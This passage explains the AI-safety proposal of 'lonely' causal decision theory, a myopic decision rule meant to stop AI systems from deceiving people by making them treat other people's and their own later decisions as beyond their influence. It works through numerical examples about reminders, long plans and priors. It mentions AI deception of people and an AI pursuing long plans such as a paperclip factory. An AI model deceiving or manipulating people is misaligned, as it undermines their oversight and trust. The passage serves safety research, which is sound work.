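All of these agents allow that their current actions may affect their later ones. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an essay on AI safety, proposes a rule that deliberately ignores this possibility. The rule, "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT), is meant to stop AI systems from deceiving people. Deceiving people means influencing their decisions, so an agent that thinks it can't influence anyone's decisions has no reason to deceive them.

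An LCDT agent starts with an ordinary causal model of the world. Before it chooses, it cuts the last link in every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then predicts those decisions using a fixed prior over the acts it might now choose. It averages over these acts to get a probability for each later decision, which stays the same whichever act it chooses.

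The LCDT agent still believes that it can change the rest of the world, so it will lay out tools that would make its later self's work easier. But it sees no point in leaving itself a reminder. Suppose writing a reminder lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 and raises the probability of finishing the two-step project from 0.5 to 0.9. An ordinary causal agent would expect to gain 7 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 2.7 by writing it, whereas an LCDT agent expects only to lose 0.1. For the same reason, it would not ask a person to open a door.

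The agent also sees no benefit in rewriting itself, so it trusts its later self by Demski and colleagues' definition, even if it expects that self to choose badly.

According to the essay, an LCDT agent can still take the first step of a long plan, such as starting to build a paperclip factory, if its prior makes it likely enough that its later self will continue. The two-step project shows how strange this dependence is. Suppose the agent would finish with probability 0.9 after starting, and obviously wouldn't finish without starting. If its prior says that it will start with probability s, then its fixed probability of finishing is 0.9s. It values starting at

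7 × 0.9s − 2 = 6.3s − 2

and declining at 0, so it starts only if s is more than about 0.32. If s is 0.8, starting looks worth about 3. If s is 0.1, it looks worth about −1.4. The two agents have the same goals and would be equally reliable once they had started, but the first starts because it expected to, and the second declines because it didn't. This is the sort of use of a probability for one's present act that Levi objects to, and here the objection seems right.

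The essay says it is unclear how an agent should calculate this prior, although the prior makes no difference in the essay's own test problems. A commenter notes that the definition doesn't specify whether the prior may take account of what has already happened. If it may, an agent halfway through a project can use that fact to predict that it will continue. If it may not, and the prior gives even odds to continuing or stopping at each step, the agent will expect a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing a plan with ten later steps, so it will start only if the reward is enormous. The essay suggests that working out which priors permit long plans would be a first step towards ruling such plans out.
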